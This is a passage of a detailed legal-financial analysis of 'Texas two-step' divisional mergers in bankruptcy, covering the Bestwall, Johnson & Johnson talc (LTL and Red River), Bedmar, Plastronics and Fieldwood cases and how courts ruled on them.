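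Claimants can also be treated equally without giving up jury trials. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit approved a section 524(g) plan for Kaiser Gypsum, which had faced more than 38,000 asbestos lawsuits. Most of its claimants could still sue, with an insurer paying the judgments and a trust covering the deductibles. Every claimant who voted supported the plan. The trust held a pledge over all the shares in the reorganised companies, so it could take them over if they failed to pay. A similar pledge over Bestwall's shares would only give claimants a small subsidiary, not Georgia-Pacific.

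The claimants mainly reply that the companies are using delay to pay less. Jon Ruckdeschel, a lawyer for asbestos claimants, told WFAE that every original member of the Bestwall committee had died. A dying person who needs money now may accept less than the claim is worth, and after the death the family may lose part of the claim's value. In Arizona, for example, an estate generally cannot recover damages for the dead person's pain and suffering. DBMP did not promise to preserve such damages until claimants' lawyers had challenged the stay.

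Delay also benefits a company that eventually pays in full. Suppose a claimant would have received $100,000 in 2017 but instead receives it nine years later. If the company earns 6 per cent a year on its money, it needs to set aside only about $59,000 in 2017 to make that payment. But Georgia-Pacific has to pay for the bankruptcy in the meantime. Clay Thompson, another claimants' lawyer, put professional fees in the Bestwall case at half a billion dollars, though WFAE says that figure is in dispute.

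The 75 per cent vote that section 524(g) requires helps explain why the case has lasted so long. Defenders of the process point out that Georgia-Pacific cannot impose a plan, which gives claimants real bargaining power. But claimants cannot use that power to leave the bankruptcy, and Georgia-Pacific can run its business normally while it waits for a better offer. Niemeyer called the section 524(g) process quicker than scattered lawsuits, but it has not been in the two-step cases, since neither Bestwall nor DBMP has yet paid claimants through a trust.

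### The trustee request and the settlement talks

The claimants and Georgia-Pacific disagree most about the funding agreement. Bloomberg Law reports that the claimants complain Bestwall would not enforce its open-ended rights and instead demanded a capped trust. The claimants' plan would let each person choose between settling with a trust and suing it. Ruckdeschel says this would preserve the full value of the funding agreement, which he puts at $27bn to $30bn. But creditors have not been able to vote on the plan. On 20 August 2026 the US Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of North Carolina (2026) listed the 24th continued hearing on the disclosure statement, a document that a court must approve before creditors can vote.

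In February the claimants asked the court to appoint a trustee or, failing that, an examiner to investigate Bestwall. They said Bestwall had "expressed zero interest" in a plan that would pay them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Bestwall Asbestos Claimants Move to Appoint Bankruptcy Trustee* (2026). A trustee would replace Bestwall's managers and could enforce the funding agreement against Georgia-Pacific with no obligation to the two companies' common owner. In June Bestwall's chief legal officer admitted that the company was exploring more bankruptcy filings but denied that it would abandon the existing case, according to Fowler's *Asbestos Spinoff Battles Bid For Trustee Takeover In Ch. 11* (2026).

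On 20 August, Judge Laura Beyer refused to appoint a trustee, finding that the appointment would not serve the creditors' interests and pointing to progress in settlement talks. Ruckdeschel objected that a trustee could have continued the same talks. Beyer had some reason for caution, because Bestwall and Georgia-Pacific said they had reached agreements in principle with several major claimants' law firms, and a new negotiator might have unsettled those agreements. But the progress came after almost nine years and during a fight over who should control the case, which suggests that the threat of a trustee may have helped bring it about.

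Four days later Beyer's court entered an agreed order that paused some related litigation and the court's work on estimating the total value of the mesothelioma claims. According to the bankruptcy docket tracker ElevenFlo (2026), Bestwall, Georgia-Pacific, the claimants' committee and the representative of future claimants must use reasonable best efforts to file detailed terms for a joint plan by 1 December 2026. If they succeed, the current claimants will still have to vote on the plan.

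## Johnson & Johnson's three attempts to settle talc claims in bankruptcy

Between 2021 and 2025, Johnson & Johnson (J&J), which makes medicines and medical devices, tried three times to settle its talc claims through a shell company's bankruptcy, and courts dismissed every case. J&J's shell filed the first case in the same North Carolina district as Bestwall and DBMP, but a judge there transferred it to New Jersey, J&J's home state. The transfer moved the case from the Fourth Circuit, which has a lenient test, to the Third Circuit, whose precedents allow a chapter 11 case only if the company is in financial distress.

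J&J sold talc baby powder for decades. In the 2010s people with mesothelioma or ovarian cancer began suing, claiming that asbestos in the powder had made them ill, which J&J denies. Lawsuits multiplied after a Missouri jury found for 22 women with ovarian cancer. An appeals court dismissed the claims of two of them and left the other 20 with a judgment of $2.24bn. J&J did much better in most other cases. According to the Third Circuit's opinion in *In re LTL Management LLC* (Ambro, 2024), the company had got more than 1,500 talc claims dismissed without paying anything and had settled about 6,800 others for just under $1bn. That is roughly $147,000 per settled claim.

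### A promise of $61.5bn

In October 2021 J&J's consumer-products subsidiary divided under Texas law. A new company, LTL Management, took the talc liabilities and, according to Mayer Brown's *Opinion Alert* (2023), had no operating assets. Under a funding agreement with LTL, J&J itself promised to pay the talc claims and bankruptcy costs, up to about $61.5bn. LTL filed for chapter 11 the same month and asked for an injunction to protect J&J and its other affiliates from talc lawsuits.

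At the first hearing, LTL's lawyer told the North Carolina court that LTL and J&J believed $2bn was more than LTL could reasonably owe for talc. The remark supported J&J's argument that the divisional merger would not harm claimants, but it also made LTL look as if it did not need bankruptcy.

The claimants' committee asked the New Jersey bankruptcy judge, Michael Kaplan, to dismiss the case. He refused in 2022 after a five-day trial. He thought bankruptcy offered claimants the best chance of prompt and fair payment, and he found LTL in financial distress because it would otherwise have to defend thousands of separate lawsuits. A unanimous Third Circuit panel reversed him on 30 January 2023, when J&J had more than 40,000 lawsuits to resolve, according to Bloomberg Law's *J&J Bankruptcy Ruling Knocks Money Deal in ‘Texas Two-Step’* (2023).

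### The Third Circuit's financial-distress test

LTL failed the Third Circuit's "good faith" test, a slightly misleading name because the debtor's motives are not decisive. The debtor has to show that its bankruptcy serves a valid purpose, such as preserving a business, and a company without financial distress has no such purpose. Claimants therefore do not have to prove bad intent, whereas in the Fourth Circuit they do.

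The court also looked only at LTL's financial distress, because the old consumer company no longer existed. Kaplan had given weight to the burden of the talc lawsuits the old company had faced for years. Ambro counted the funding agreement among LTL's resources, calling it "an ATM disguised as a contract." LTL could draw on it whenever a talc bill came due, and it had no business of its own that the payments could disrupt.

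J&J had supplied much of the evidence against itself. *In re LTL Management LLC* (Ambro, 2023) relied on the $2bn remark, on a court filing in which LTL had said it was unlikely to need anything close to the full $61.5bn, and on a clause of the funding agreement stating that LTL could meet all its obligations. These statements would have helped J&J prove that LTL was solvent in a fraudulent transfer suit, but here they showed, as the claimants argued, that LTL was not in financial distress.

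Kaplan had feared that LTL would face many more verdicts as large as the one in Missouri. Ambro thought Kaplan had assumed too much. His projections treated most claims as if they would go to trial and win. J&J had also been through 49 talc trials before the bankruptcy and had called the Missouri case unrepresentative. But according to ABI's *Third Circuit Reverses and Dismisses J&J's 'Baby Powder' Chapter 11 Case*, Ambro said LTL might belong in bankruptcy if more judgments of that size arrived.

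He accepted that J&J might sincerely believe bankruptcy was best for everyone. But he objected that it takes away a claimant's chance to go before a jury, which he would allow only when necessary. He declined to say whether a company may ever use a divisional merger to get rid of liability for a bad product.

### Refiling with less money

Kaplan formally dismissed the case on 4 April 2023. Within hours, LTL replaced its funding agreement with a weaker one and filed for chapter 11 again. The new promise came from HoldCo, an intermediate holding company that was LTL's direct parent. J&J guaranteed it only to fund a settlement trust under a bankruptcy plan, so claimants who sued LTL outside bankruptcy could no longer count on J&J's money. LTL's chief legal officer admitted that the company had accepted the smaller agreement to address the Third Circuit's reasons for dismissal.

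J&J now proposed to pay $8.9bn into a trust, although eighteen months earlier it and LTL had thought $2bn was too much. The amount would rise to about $12bn over time, according to Nachawati Law Group's *Victims, Johnson & Johnson Reach Multibillion-Dollar Resolution of Talc-Cancer Lawsuits* (2023). Lawyers for tens of thousands of claimants supported the offer.

Kaplan held a four-day trial and dismissed the second case in July 2023. He compared LTL's resources with its own expert's worst-case estimate of $21bn for all present and future talc claims.

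| | First agreement | Second agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to pay outside bankruptcy | J&J | HoldCo |
| Value of the promise | About $61.5bn | About $30bn if HoldCo kept operating, or $22.3bn in a forced sale of its assets |
| Surplus over the $21bn worst case | $40.5bn | $9bn, or $1.3bn in a forced sale |

The margin in a forced sale was thin, but the $21bn estimate was pessimistic because the expert had assumed that LTL would fight every claim aggressively and lose. LTL replied that he had left out the possibility of enormous verdicts, but it had no evidence of how likely or large they might be.

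The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal on 25 July 2024. Its opinion does not bind later panels, but it clarifies the test. A company can file before it is insolvent if it shows with real evidence that insolvency is a realistic prospect. A shortage of cash can also count as distress, as can trouble with lenders, suppliers, customers or employees. The possibility that HoldCo might have to sell assets to pay LTL's bills did not help LTL, because the court again measured only the debtor's own distress.

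The lawyers who supported the $8.9bn offer argued that the court should let the case continue anyway because so many claimants wanted it. The Bankruptcy Code has an exception for unusual circumstances in which dismissal would hurt creditors. Kaplan held that the exception cannot prevent dismissal when the debtor is not in financial distress, and Ambro agreed. The lawyers' argument has some appeal, since nobody had asked those claimants whether they would rather wait for a jury. But J&J could have settled with every willing claimant outside bankruptcy, and it needed the court to bind those who had refused.

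### Too much backing or too little

A company planning a two-step in the Third Circuit therefore can't back the shell too generously, because a court will dismiss the bankruptcy if the shell isn't in financial distress. If the company backs the shell thinly, the shell may qualify for bankruptcy, but its creditors can argue that the division or a later change to the agreement was a fraudulent transfer.

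If LTL had accepted a promise worth only $15bn, it would have been $6bn short in its worst case and could have argued more easily that it was in distress. But giving up a right to as much as $61.5bn would then have left it unable to pay its debts, which would support a claim of constructive fraud. J&J could reply that LTL lost little of real value, because it would never have drawn most of the $61.5bn. The stronger that reply is, the harder it is to argue that LTL was short of money.

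LTL's actual agreement did not go that far, but LTL still gave up more than $30bn of promised funding and most of its recourse to J&J. Claimants have sued over that exchange in a federal district court in New Jersey. Ambro left the question to that court because LTL's lack of financial distress was enough to decide the bankruptcy appeal.

Distress does not require insolvency, so a planner might narrowly escape this bind by giving a shell enough money to pay its claims eventually but not on time. But a shell has no customers to lose or factories to neglect, so it could not show most of the other kinds of distress that Ambro listed. The planner is also likely to leave documents like the chief legal officer's admission, which a creditor could use to prove actual intent. The Bestwall and DBMP cases showed that the bind hardly exists in the Fourth Circuit.

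### Red River and the early vote

J&J made its third attempt in Texas. In May 2024 it offered $6.475bn over 25 years to settle present and future ovarian cancer claims, which made up 99 per cent of the talc lawsuits against it, according to RTTNews' *J&J Proposes $6.475 Bln To Settle Ovarian Cancer Lawsuits*. The offer excluded mesothelioma claims. J&J asked claimants to vote before any company filed for bankruptcy, in what lawyers call a prepackaged plan. If 75 per cent accepted, the share that section 524(g) requires for an asbestos trust, J&J would create another shell company to make the filing. Negotiations raised the offer to about $9bn.

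The shell, Red River Talc, filed for bankruptcy in Houston in September 2024 and claimed 83 per cent support among more than 90,000 claimants. Houston is in the Fifth Circuit, where the Third Circuit's rulings do not bind judges and a debtor's finances are only one factor in deciding whether to dismiss a case. Judge Christopher Lopez refused opponents' request to move the case to New Jersey. After a two-week trial in February 2025, he rejected the plan and dismissed the case on 31 March.

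His longest objection concerned the vote. At first, only 70 per cent of the votes were for the plan. Then a law firm changed the votes of 11,000 clients from no to yes, which accounts for almost all of the rise to 83 per cent. ABI reports that those clients, women with cancer, had two business days and a weekend to respond. Most of the law firms that voted on their clients' behalf relied on engagement letters that gave them no authority to do so, and Lopez thought the lawyers had probably been settling claims without their clients' approval. He found that at least half of the votes could not be counted.

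J&J had contributed to these problems by rushing the vote. According to *Houston Judge Rejects $9B Bankruptcy Effort By J&J* (Curriden, 2025), the company knew that the Texas lawyer Mikal Watts had one week to collect votes from 17,000 clients, but refused his request for an extension.

Accounts of the ruling differ on whether Lopez thought J&J had acted in bad faith. Cadwalader's law-firm briefing, *Johnson & Johnson’s “Red River” Bankruptcy Strategy Sinks on Third-Party Release Issues* (2025), says that he treated the voting irregularities as evidence of a lack of good faith. Curriden reports that he rejected the claimants' bad-faith argument, held that resolving mass injury claims is a valid use of bankruptcy, and found no collusion. The passages Curriden quotes support his account, although Lopez also wrote that J&J's side had rushed the vote to get to 75 per cent "at any cost". Lopez's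 ruling is therefore a weaker precedent against two-steps than the Third Circuit's. A company with a properly run vote and a narrower plan could argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

### Purdue Pharma and releases for other companies

This plan would have failed even with a better-run vote, because J&J also wanted releases that would end claimants' right to sue companies that were not in bankruptcy. Such releases are the main benefit of a two-step for a parent company, since the shell's discharge does not protect the parent. Bankruptcy judges in some parts of the country used to grant them over claimants' objections if the released party paid enough.

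In June 2024, the same month J&J began collecting votes, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* that the Bankruptcy Code does not let a judge take away people's claims against someone who is not bankrupt unless those people consent. Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, but had offered to pay billions of dollars into the company's bankruptcy plan in return for an end to opioid lawsuits against them.

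Congress made an exception for asbestos cases in section 524(g), which expressly allows some protection for third parties. Lopez, following decisions of the Second and Third Circuits, read it as covering only claims that derive from the debtor's own liability. Red River's plan protected about 700 other entities, including retailers that had sold the powder. A woman who sues a retailer over what the retailer itself sold her is not really making a claim against Red River. J&J could not simply remove the retailers from the plan, because they would have asked J&J to reimburse them for any damages they paid. Lopez concluded that the plan could not work without them.

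That left J&J subject to the general rule in *Purdue* against releases without consent. Claimants could not opt out of the releases, and even those who voted no would have lost their claims. Red River pointed out that the Supreme Court had declined to say whether that rule applies to a plan that pays claims in full. Lopez answered that the plan did not pay in full, since one claimant already had a verdict larger than the plan would have paid, and that the Fifth Circuit had prohibited releases without consent long before *Purdue*.

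Lopez's first answer would defeat most plans for injury claims. A supplier owed $50,000 under a contract is paid in full when it receives $50,000. But nobody knows what a cancer claim is worth until a jury values it or the claimant accepts an offer, so a plan can only pay an estimate. Lopez accepted that contract debts might be different, which could matter to a company trying to shed commercial obligations. But contract creditors would have less reason to object to a plan that really paid them in full.

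Judges who reject a plan usually let the debtor write another, but Lopez dismissed Red River's case because he thought the plan needed rethinking from the beginning after *Purdue*. He also noted that Red River was not a real company and had no jobs to save. Randi Ellis, the court-appointed representative of people who had not yet fallen ill, asked him to reconsider, arguing that dismissal would make it harder for them to recover compensation. He refused that April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Future Claims Rep for J&J Loses Bid to Revive Bankruptcy Plan* (2025).

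### Back to the ordinary courts

J&J did not appeal. It announced that it would fight the cases in court and reverse about $7bn that it had set aside for the bankruptcy (Johnson & Johnson, 2025). It said it had won 16 of the 17 ovarian cancer cases tried in the previous eleven years.

Mesothelioma trials soon produced very large verdicts. A Los Angeles jury awarded $966m to the family of Mae Moore in October 2025, and a Baltimore jury awarded $1.5bn in December, according to *Jury* (2026), an article on a website for people with asbestos disease. Judges often reduce awards of this size, but in June 2026 a Minnesota judge upheld a $65.5m verdict for a mother of three, according to Law360's *J&J Fails To Undo $65.5M Verdict In Minn. Talc Cancer Case*. J&J has settled about 95 per cent of the mesothelioma lawsuits filed against it.

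Ovarian cancer claimants did worse. In February 2026 a Philadelphia jury awarded $250,000 to the estate of Gayle Emerson, who had used the powder for more than 45 years. J&J called the sum a token and said it would appeal. In June a Los Angeles jury cleared J&J of liability for the deaths of three women after a six-week trial, according to Law360's *J&J Cleared Of Talc Liability In LA Bellwether Trial*. The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides judge what the other cases are worth.

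One federal judge in New Jersey, Michael Shipp, was handling the preparations for trial in most of the ovarian claims together. The claimants needed expert witnesses to testify that talc powder can cause ovarian cancer and that it caused the cancer of the woman who was suing. In January 2026 a retired judge advising Shipp recommended that he let the experts testify on the first point. Telegraph India's *Experts can testify about suspected Johnson & Johnson talc products' cancer link* put the number of lawsuits at more than 67,500.

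The second point went badly for the claimants. According to a press release from Johnson & Johnson (2026), they withdrew their experts on individual causation in two test cases after a hearing. On 22 July Shipp ordered the claimants to explain why he should not dismiss the remaining claims. Five days later J&J and the leading claimants' firms announced a settlement. The timing suggests that the claimants' lawyers were settling from a weak position, though J&J's account is one-sided and the order was not a dismissal.

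J&J committed $5.5bn for roughly 76,000 remaining ovarian claims. It will pay at most $3bn in 2027 and the rest no earlier than 2028. The deal takes effect only if at least 95 per cent of the claims join it. That is higher than the 75 per cent vote in bankruptcy, but a woman who refuses this deal keeps her lawsuit. Levin Papantonio, one of the claimants' law firms, urged its clients to accept and described the $5.5bn as a minimum in *After a Decade of Fighting Johnson & Johnson, Families Win* (2026).

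The settlement was still only proposed and needed the 95 per cent when J&J announced its third-quarter results on 13 October, according to Exame's *O que é o 'acordo do talco'* (2026). J&J recorded $5.519bn of litigation costs for the quarter, and its net profit fell to $210m from $5.15bn a year earlier.

Trials outside the deal continue. On 6 November a Massachusetts jury awarded $1.9m over a powder user's mesothelioma, finding that J&J had caused the illness but not the death (Salvatore, 2026, *J&J Hit With $1.9M Verdict Over Talc User's Cancer*). Later that month a federal judge in New Jersey narrowed a class action by women who fear they will develop ovarian cancer, leaving claims from only seven states and the District of Columbia (Capriel, 2026, *NJ Judge Limits J&J Talc Class Action To 7 States, DC*).

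A group of British claimants is also outside the settlement. Mondaq's *UK Talc Litigation* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the first stage of their trial. They are suing both J&J and Kenvue, the consumer-health business that separated from J&J in August 2023. J&J kept the American and Canadian talc liabilities in that separation and agreed to indemnify Kenvue for them, whereas Kerr-McGee had left its old liabilities with the smaller company, Tronox.

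### What the plan and the courts were worth to claimants

Red River told Lopez that its plan would pay claimants twice as much as they would ever receive from the courts. The claimants who opposed the plan said that large injury cases usually end in settlements and that they could get a better one without bankruptcy. The July 2026 settlement allows a rough check on both predictions.

| | Total | People or claims | Average before legal fees |
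|---|---|---|---|
| Settlements before October 2021, all talc claims | Just under $1bn | About 6,800 | $147,000 |
| Missouri judgment | $2.24bn | 20 | $112m |
| Red River plan | $9bn | About 90,000 | $100,000 |
| July 2026 settlement | $5.5bn | About 76,000 | $72,000 |

If the plan had really been worth twice what claimants would get in court, the average court award would have been about $50,000. The settlement is worth more than that but less than the plan, so the opponents have not got the better offer they hoped for either. Chapman (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement after $9 billion deal*, compares the two totals, which makes the women who voted no look $3.5bn worse off.

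The difference for an individual woman is probably smaller. The $9bn had to cover people who would fall ill later as well as those who had already sued. If the trust had kept a hypothetical quarter of the money for future claimants, current claimants would have averaged $75,000, almost the same as under the settlement. J&J would also have paid the $9bn over time. An average is a poor guide to any particular case, since a woman with a strong claim might have received far more than one with thin medical records.

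Lopez saw merit in the argument for the plan. He noted that courts held only about ten J&J talc trials a year, so many claimants would die before their cases reached a jury, and that J&J usually won. At that rate 90,000 trials would take 9,000 years. Nobody expected that many trials, because a few verdicts normally set a price for settling the rest. But J&J's bankruptcies had halted most talc lawsuits for more than three years, which delayed the verdicts that might have set that price. J&J could then cite the backlog as a reason to prefer bankruptcy.

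Claimants who opposed the plan also took a risk. If Shipp had dismissed the remaining federal claims, those women might have received nothing, but J&J might have had to offer more than $9bn if he had allowed their experts to testify. The settlement falls between those outcomes, and any woman who thinks $72,000 is too little can still turn it down and sue J&J.

Future claimants have the most reason to regret the plan's failure. Red River's trust would have held money for them, and Ellis could argue on their behalf. Now they will have to sue for themselves and will face the same difficulty proving what caused their cancer. They can at least sue J&J itself, which had sales of $25.4bn in the third quarter of 2026.

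## Leases, royalties and oil wells: obligations that are not injury claims

The women who sued Johnson & Johnson could not negotiate in advance over who would pay if its powder made them ill. Landlords, inventors and regulators can usually protect themselves beforehand. A landlord can ask for a parent company's guarantee, an inventor can write a royalty into a contract, and a regulator can demand a bond. National Resilience, Plastronics and Fieldwood Energy each used a divisional merger to move obligations owed to such parties, and some of these protections worked much better than others.

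### National Resilience's unwanted leases

National Resilience began in 2020 with plans to make medicines in the United States. It raised about $2bn and took on more factories and laboratories than its customers needed. Some of these sites never opened. By March 2025 it had about $100m in cash, enough for two or three months, according to the Delaware bankruptcy court in *In re Bedmar, LLC*. Investors would not provide long-term funding while the group was paying for idle sites.

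Management considered a chapter 11 filing for the whole group but chose a division under Delaware law instead. Existing investors lent about $135m to pay for the division and keep the business running, in return for a promise of 3.5 times their money plus interest. The group secured the loan on equipment and other movable property that no lender had a claim on before, so the investors had a claim on that property ahead of the landlords.

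On 3 June 2025 the division produced a new company, Bedmar. It received leases for seven sites, $41.4m in cash and receivables, and a 51 per cent stake in an affiliate, but had no employees and no income. Four of the leases later reached trial, and their landlords included Harvard University. As a precaution, these landlords had obtained guarantees of the rent from the group's parent company. The division moved the guarantees to Bedmar as well, so the same shell held both the tenant's and the parent's obligations.

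Six days later Bedmar filed for bankruptcy and asked to reject the leases. Rejection lets a debtor stop performing a contract and leaves the other side with a claim for damages. Section 502(b)(6) of the Bankruptcy Code caps a landlord's claim at unpaid rent plus future rent for one year or 15 per cent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, and the 15 per cent cannot exceed three years. If a lease has ten years left at $5m a year, the landlord can claim only $7.5m of the $50m in future rent.

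Bedmar's leases committed it to about $372m, and it calculated the landlords' capped claims at $32.96m. It proposed to pay that capped amount in full and argued that the landlords therefore had no right to vote on the plan.

Congress wrote the cap so that a landlord's claim for many years of rent would not leave too little for a bankrupt tenant's other creditors. Bedmar had almost no other creditors, so most of the $339m difference would have gone to the group's owners, who would have kept the profitable sites.

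### Why the judge called the distress manufactured

Octus' *Bankruptcy Court Dismisses Delaware Two-Step Divisional Merger Chapter 11* describes the case as the first attempt to combine a Delaware divisional merger with a chapter 11 filing. Judge J. Kate Stickles dismissed it on 29 August 2025. Delaware is in the Third Circuit, so she applied the financial-distress test under which Johnson & Johnson's first two filings had been dismissed.

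Stickles began with Bedmar's schedules, which listed $41.45m of assets against the $32.96m of capped claims. Bedmar was also up to date with its rent, and no landlord had sued. Cleary Gottlieb's *Delaware Bankruptcy Court Dismisses “Delaware Two-Step” Filing for Lack of Good Faith* (2025) points out that she cited no precedent for using the capped figure. The criticism is fair, because the cap applies only after a debtor rejects its leases, and she acknowledged that she had not yet allowed Bedmar to do so. Bedmar's assets covered about 11% of the full $372m it owed.

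Her other reason does not depend on the cap. She found that even if Bedmar owed more than it owned, the group had designed it that way. Before Bedmar existed, managers had decided what it would own and owe and had planned its bankruptcy. Its independent manager, the retired bankruptcy judge Christopher Sontchi, had no part in choosing its assets and liabilities. She called Bedmar's distress "manufactured" because the company had never done any business that could have got it into trouble.

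Johnson & Johnson's shells failed the test because generous funding agreements left them too well protected. Bedmar had no funding agreement. When a lawyer asked Sontchi whether the parent would add money if the claims turned out higher than expected, he said he expected it to but had no guarantee. If Stickles's reasoning is right, a planner cannot meet the test by giving a new shell too little money instead. But she limited her ruling to the facts of the case, and it does not bind other bankruptcy judges.

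Bedmar's strongest argument was that the group really was in distress. William Marth, the chief executive, testified that the division saved more than 1,500 jobs. If the whole group had filed for bankruptcy, the same cap would have applied, and the landlords might have received only part of the capped amount. Stickles refused to consider what would have happened in that case. The Third Circuit tells judges to examine the debtor alone unless another company has guaranteed substantially all of the debtor's debts.

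The cash crisis was real, but the company that suffered it is legally separate from the one in court. Ignoring the crisis for that reason is less odd than it may seem, because the group created the separation to keep its healthy business away from the landlords. Marth wrote in an email that he had "used a legal tool to rid Resilience of the toxic sites". In a bankruptcy of the whole group, the landlords could have bargained over the profitable sites and would have ranked ahead of the shareholders.

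The ruling still lets some tenants use the cap. The Third Circuit has let an insolvent company file for chapter 11 partly to reduce a landlord's claim. In 2004 it threw out a filing by a tenant with plenty of cash, and Dickinson Wright's *Colorado Bankruptcy Court Pushes Back on Chapter 11 Filings by Solvent Debtors* treats that decision as the leading case. Stickles treated Bedmar like the tenant with plenty of cash.

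Dismissal restored the landlords' full claims, but Bedmar might not have been able to pay them. About $36.7m of its assets was a receivable from another company in the group. Sontchi said the receivable was meant to pay claims under a confirmed plan. A financial controller at an outside firm he had hired for Bedmar testified that she had never seen a promissory note for it. Stickles did not decide whether the division itself was valid. To recover from the rest of the group, the landlords would have to bring another lawsuit. Delaware's joint liability rule would help them if a court found a fraudulent transfer.

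### A royalty that stayed with the sales

Plastronics Socket, a Texas company, makes sockets that hold computer chips during testing. In 2004 it hired Dong Weon Hwang, who had invented a cheaper kind of spring pin for connecting to the chips. The next year it promised him 3 per cent of its sales of the pins and of the price of any socket that contained them. Hwang left in 2008 to found his own company in Korea. By the time of the lawsuit, Plastronics Socket had sold more than $65m of sockets with the pins and had not paid him a royalty (Dyk 2022, *Plastronics Socket Partners v. Hwang*).

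In 2012 the company divided under Texas law. A new sister company, Plastronics H-Pin, took over pin manufacturing and all rights and duties under the royalty contract. It sold the pins only to Plastronics Socket, which put them in sockets and sold the sockets to customers. According to a planning document, the aim was to "sell at cost to Plastronics as a master distributor, therefore never worrying about royalties".

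For example, using invented prices, the contract would give Hwang $3 on a socket that sells for $100. After the division, the company that owed him royalties sold only the pins inside the socket. If it sold them for $10, it would owe him 30 cents. He would lose the other $2.70 even though customers bought the same sockets from the same company at the same price.

A jury awarded Hwang $1,361,860, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, upheld the award in January 2022. Judge Timothy Dyk held that the Texas statute does not let a company "eliminate royalty payments due under a contract with the predecessor entity". Both companies were liable for royalties on pins and sockets, whichever of them made the sale.

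The court did not declare the division void or treat it as a fraudulent transfer. Hwang did not have to show that Plastronics H-Pin was insolvent, that it had received too little in return, or that anyone meant to cheat him. Dyk relied on the clause in the Texas code that protects creditors' existing rights, a 1989 legislative report, and the general contract-law rule that a company cannot assign a contract right if doing so would materially reduce the contract's value to the other side.

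Dyk's contract rule concerns the assignment of rights, but Plastronics had tried to get rid of a duty. Under a more directly relevant rule of contract law, someone who transfers a duty normally remains liable for it unless the party owed the duty agrees otherwise. For example, a contractor who hires a subcontractor is still responsible for getting the house built.

A division does not normally breach a ban on assignment, as Sidley illustrates with a 2019 ruling in the same lawsuit. Plastronics could therefore put the royalty contract in the new company, but the old company still owed the money.

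A broad reading of Dyk's opinion would defeat every Texas two-step, because anyone with a claim against the old company could collect from the operating company without proving a fraudulent transfer. Claimants cannot count on courts adopting that reading. Dyk cited the DBMP bankruptcy judge in support, but that judge had told asbestos claimants that their remedy was a fraudulent transfer suit. The opinion is also nonprecedential, so it does not bind even later Federal Circuit panels, and Texas courts decide for themselves what a Texas statute means.

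A narrower reading fits the facts better. Plastronics Socket had signed the contract itself, survived the division, and kept making the sales that triggered the royalty. The statute also helps Hwang. As quoted in *Texas Twists in M&A* (Crispin, Egan and colleagues, 2022), it frees the other companies from a debt allocated to one of them, except a surviving company that already owed it. Old CertainTeed avoided that exception by ceasing to exist on the day it divided. If Plastronics Socket had done the same, leaving two new companies, Hwang would have had a harder case.

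Even so, Hwang could not recover all his unpaid royalties. The lawsuit began in January 2018, and Texas allows four years to sue for breach of contract, so the jury could count only royalties due after 19 January 2014. The same limit led the appeals court to cancel a $622,606 award to Plastronics. The jury had made that award because Hwang licensed his Korean patent without the company's consent, but he had done so in 2008.

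### Fieldwood and the duty to plug wells

Companies that drill for oil in federal waters must plug the wells, decommission the pipelines, remove the platforms and clear the seabed when they finish. This duty applies to earlier leaseholders as well as current ones (Liskow & Lewis, *Fifth Circuit Affirms Surety Cannot Recover from Former Offshore Lessees*, 2025). A company that sells its lease remains responsible for the wells and platforms that existed while it held the lease. If the buyer fails to clean them up, the government can order the seller to do it.

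Fieldwood Energy bought many of its Gulf of Mexico fields from Apache, another oil company, in 2013. Apache knew that it might have to plug the wells if Fieldwood did not, so it required about $500m in security. When Fieldwood failed, Apache held letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay on demand, and surety bonds, which are similar promises from insurers, known as sureties (*Zurich American Insurance Company v. Apache Corporation*, U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2024).

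| Security for Apache | Amount | Insurer that bears the loss if Fieldwood cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Four Deutsche Bank letters of credit | $300m | Zurich |
| One further Deutsche Bank letter of credit | $50m | HCC International |
| Surety bond | $75m | Everest |
| Surety bond | $73m | Philadelphia |

Fieldwood filed for bankruptcy in August 2020 with $1.8bn of debt and clean-up obligations estimated at $7bn, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fieldwood Energy's Bankruptcy Oil Well Cleanup Plan Approved*. It divided inside the bankruptcy, whereas National Resilience and CertainTeed had divided beforehand. Creditors and the federal government could therefore object before anything moved. The plan that took effect on 27 August 2021 had three parts:

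- **A sale.** Lenders bought some of the assets by cancelling about $1.03bn of the debt Fieldwood owed them and adding up to $105m in cash, according to Vinson & Elkins' *5th Circuit*.
- **Divisions.** Fieldwood split under Texas law into several companies. One of them, FWE I, took the old Apache fields and the agreement that required Fieldwood to plug their wells.
- **Abandonment.** Fieldwood gave up other fields under agreements with the government.

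Earlier owners expected to pay for much of the clean-up. According to Offshore Engineer's *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*, BP thought its share could reach $340m and said it would try to recover whatever it had to spend. Shell objected to releasing Apache from its own obligations.

Apache's sureties also objected to the plan, arguing that FWE I would never earn enough to plug its wells, so Apache would do the work and bill them for it. They then settled, withdrew their objections and gave up every defence to payment that existed when the plan took effect.

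Their prediction came true twelve days after the plan began, when GOM Shelf, a company grouped with FWE I, told federal regulators that it was defaulting on its duty to plug wells and decommission pipelines. The regulators ordered earlier leaseholders, including Apache, to do the work. Apache began and charged its costs to a trust funded partly by Fieldwood's oil revenue.

In June 2023 the sureties sued to cancel the bonds. They claimed that Apache had deliberately caused the default so that it could collect on them, and that it had already taken tens of millions of dollars from the trust for "maintenance and monitoring" that the trust did not cover. A state court refused to stop Apache from drawing on the bonds. The bankruptcy court then declared the whole lawsuit void because the sureties were reviving arguments they had settled, and in September 2024 it ordered them to pay Apache's legal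 fees. It held that a quick default did not by itself show that Apache had caused it.

The sureties' complaint still describes a weakness in the arrangement, because a company with security for a clean-up has little reason to mind if the shell with first responsibility for the work defaults. But their complaint was about who should pay. More important for the public, Apache began plugging wells soon after the company responsible for plugging them defaulted. The sureties had promised to pay "under any and all circumstances", in the words of Zurich's bonds, so FWE I's weakness did not matter.

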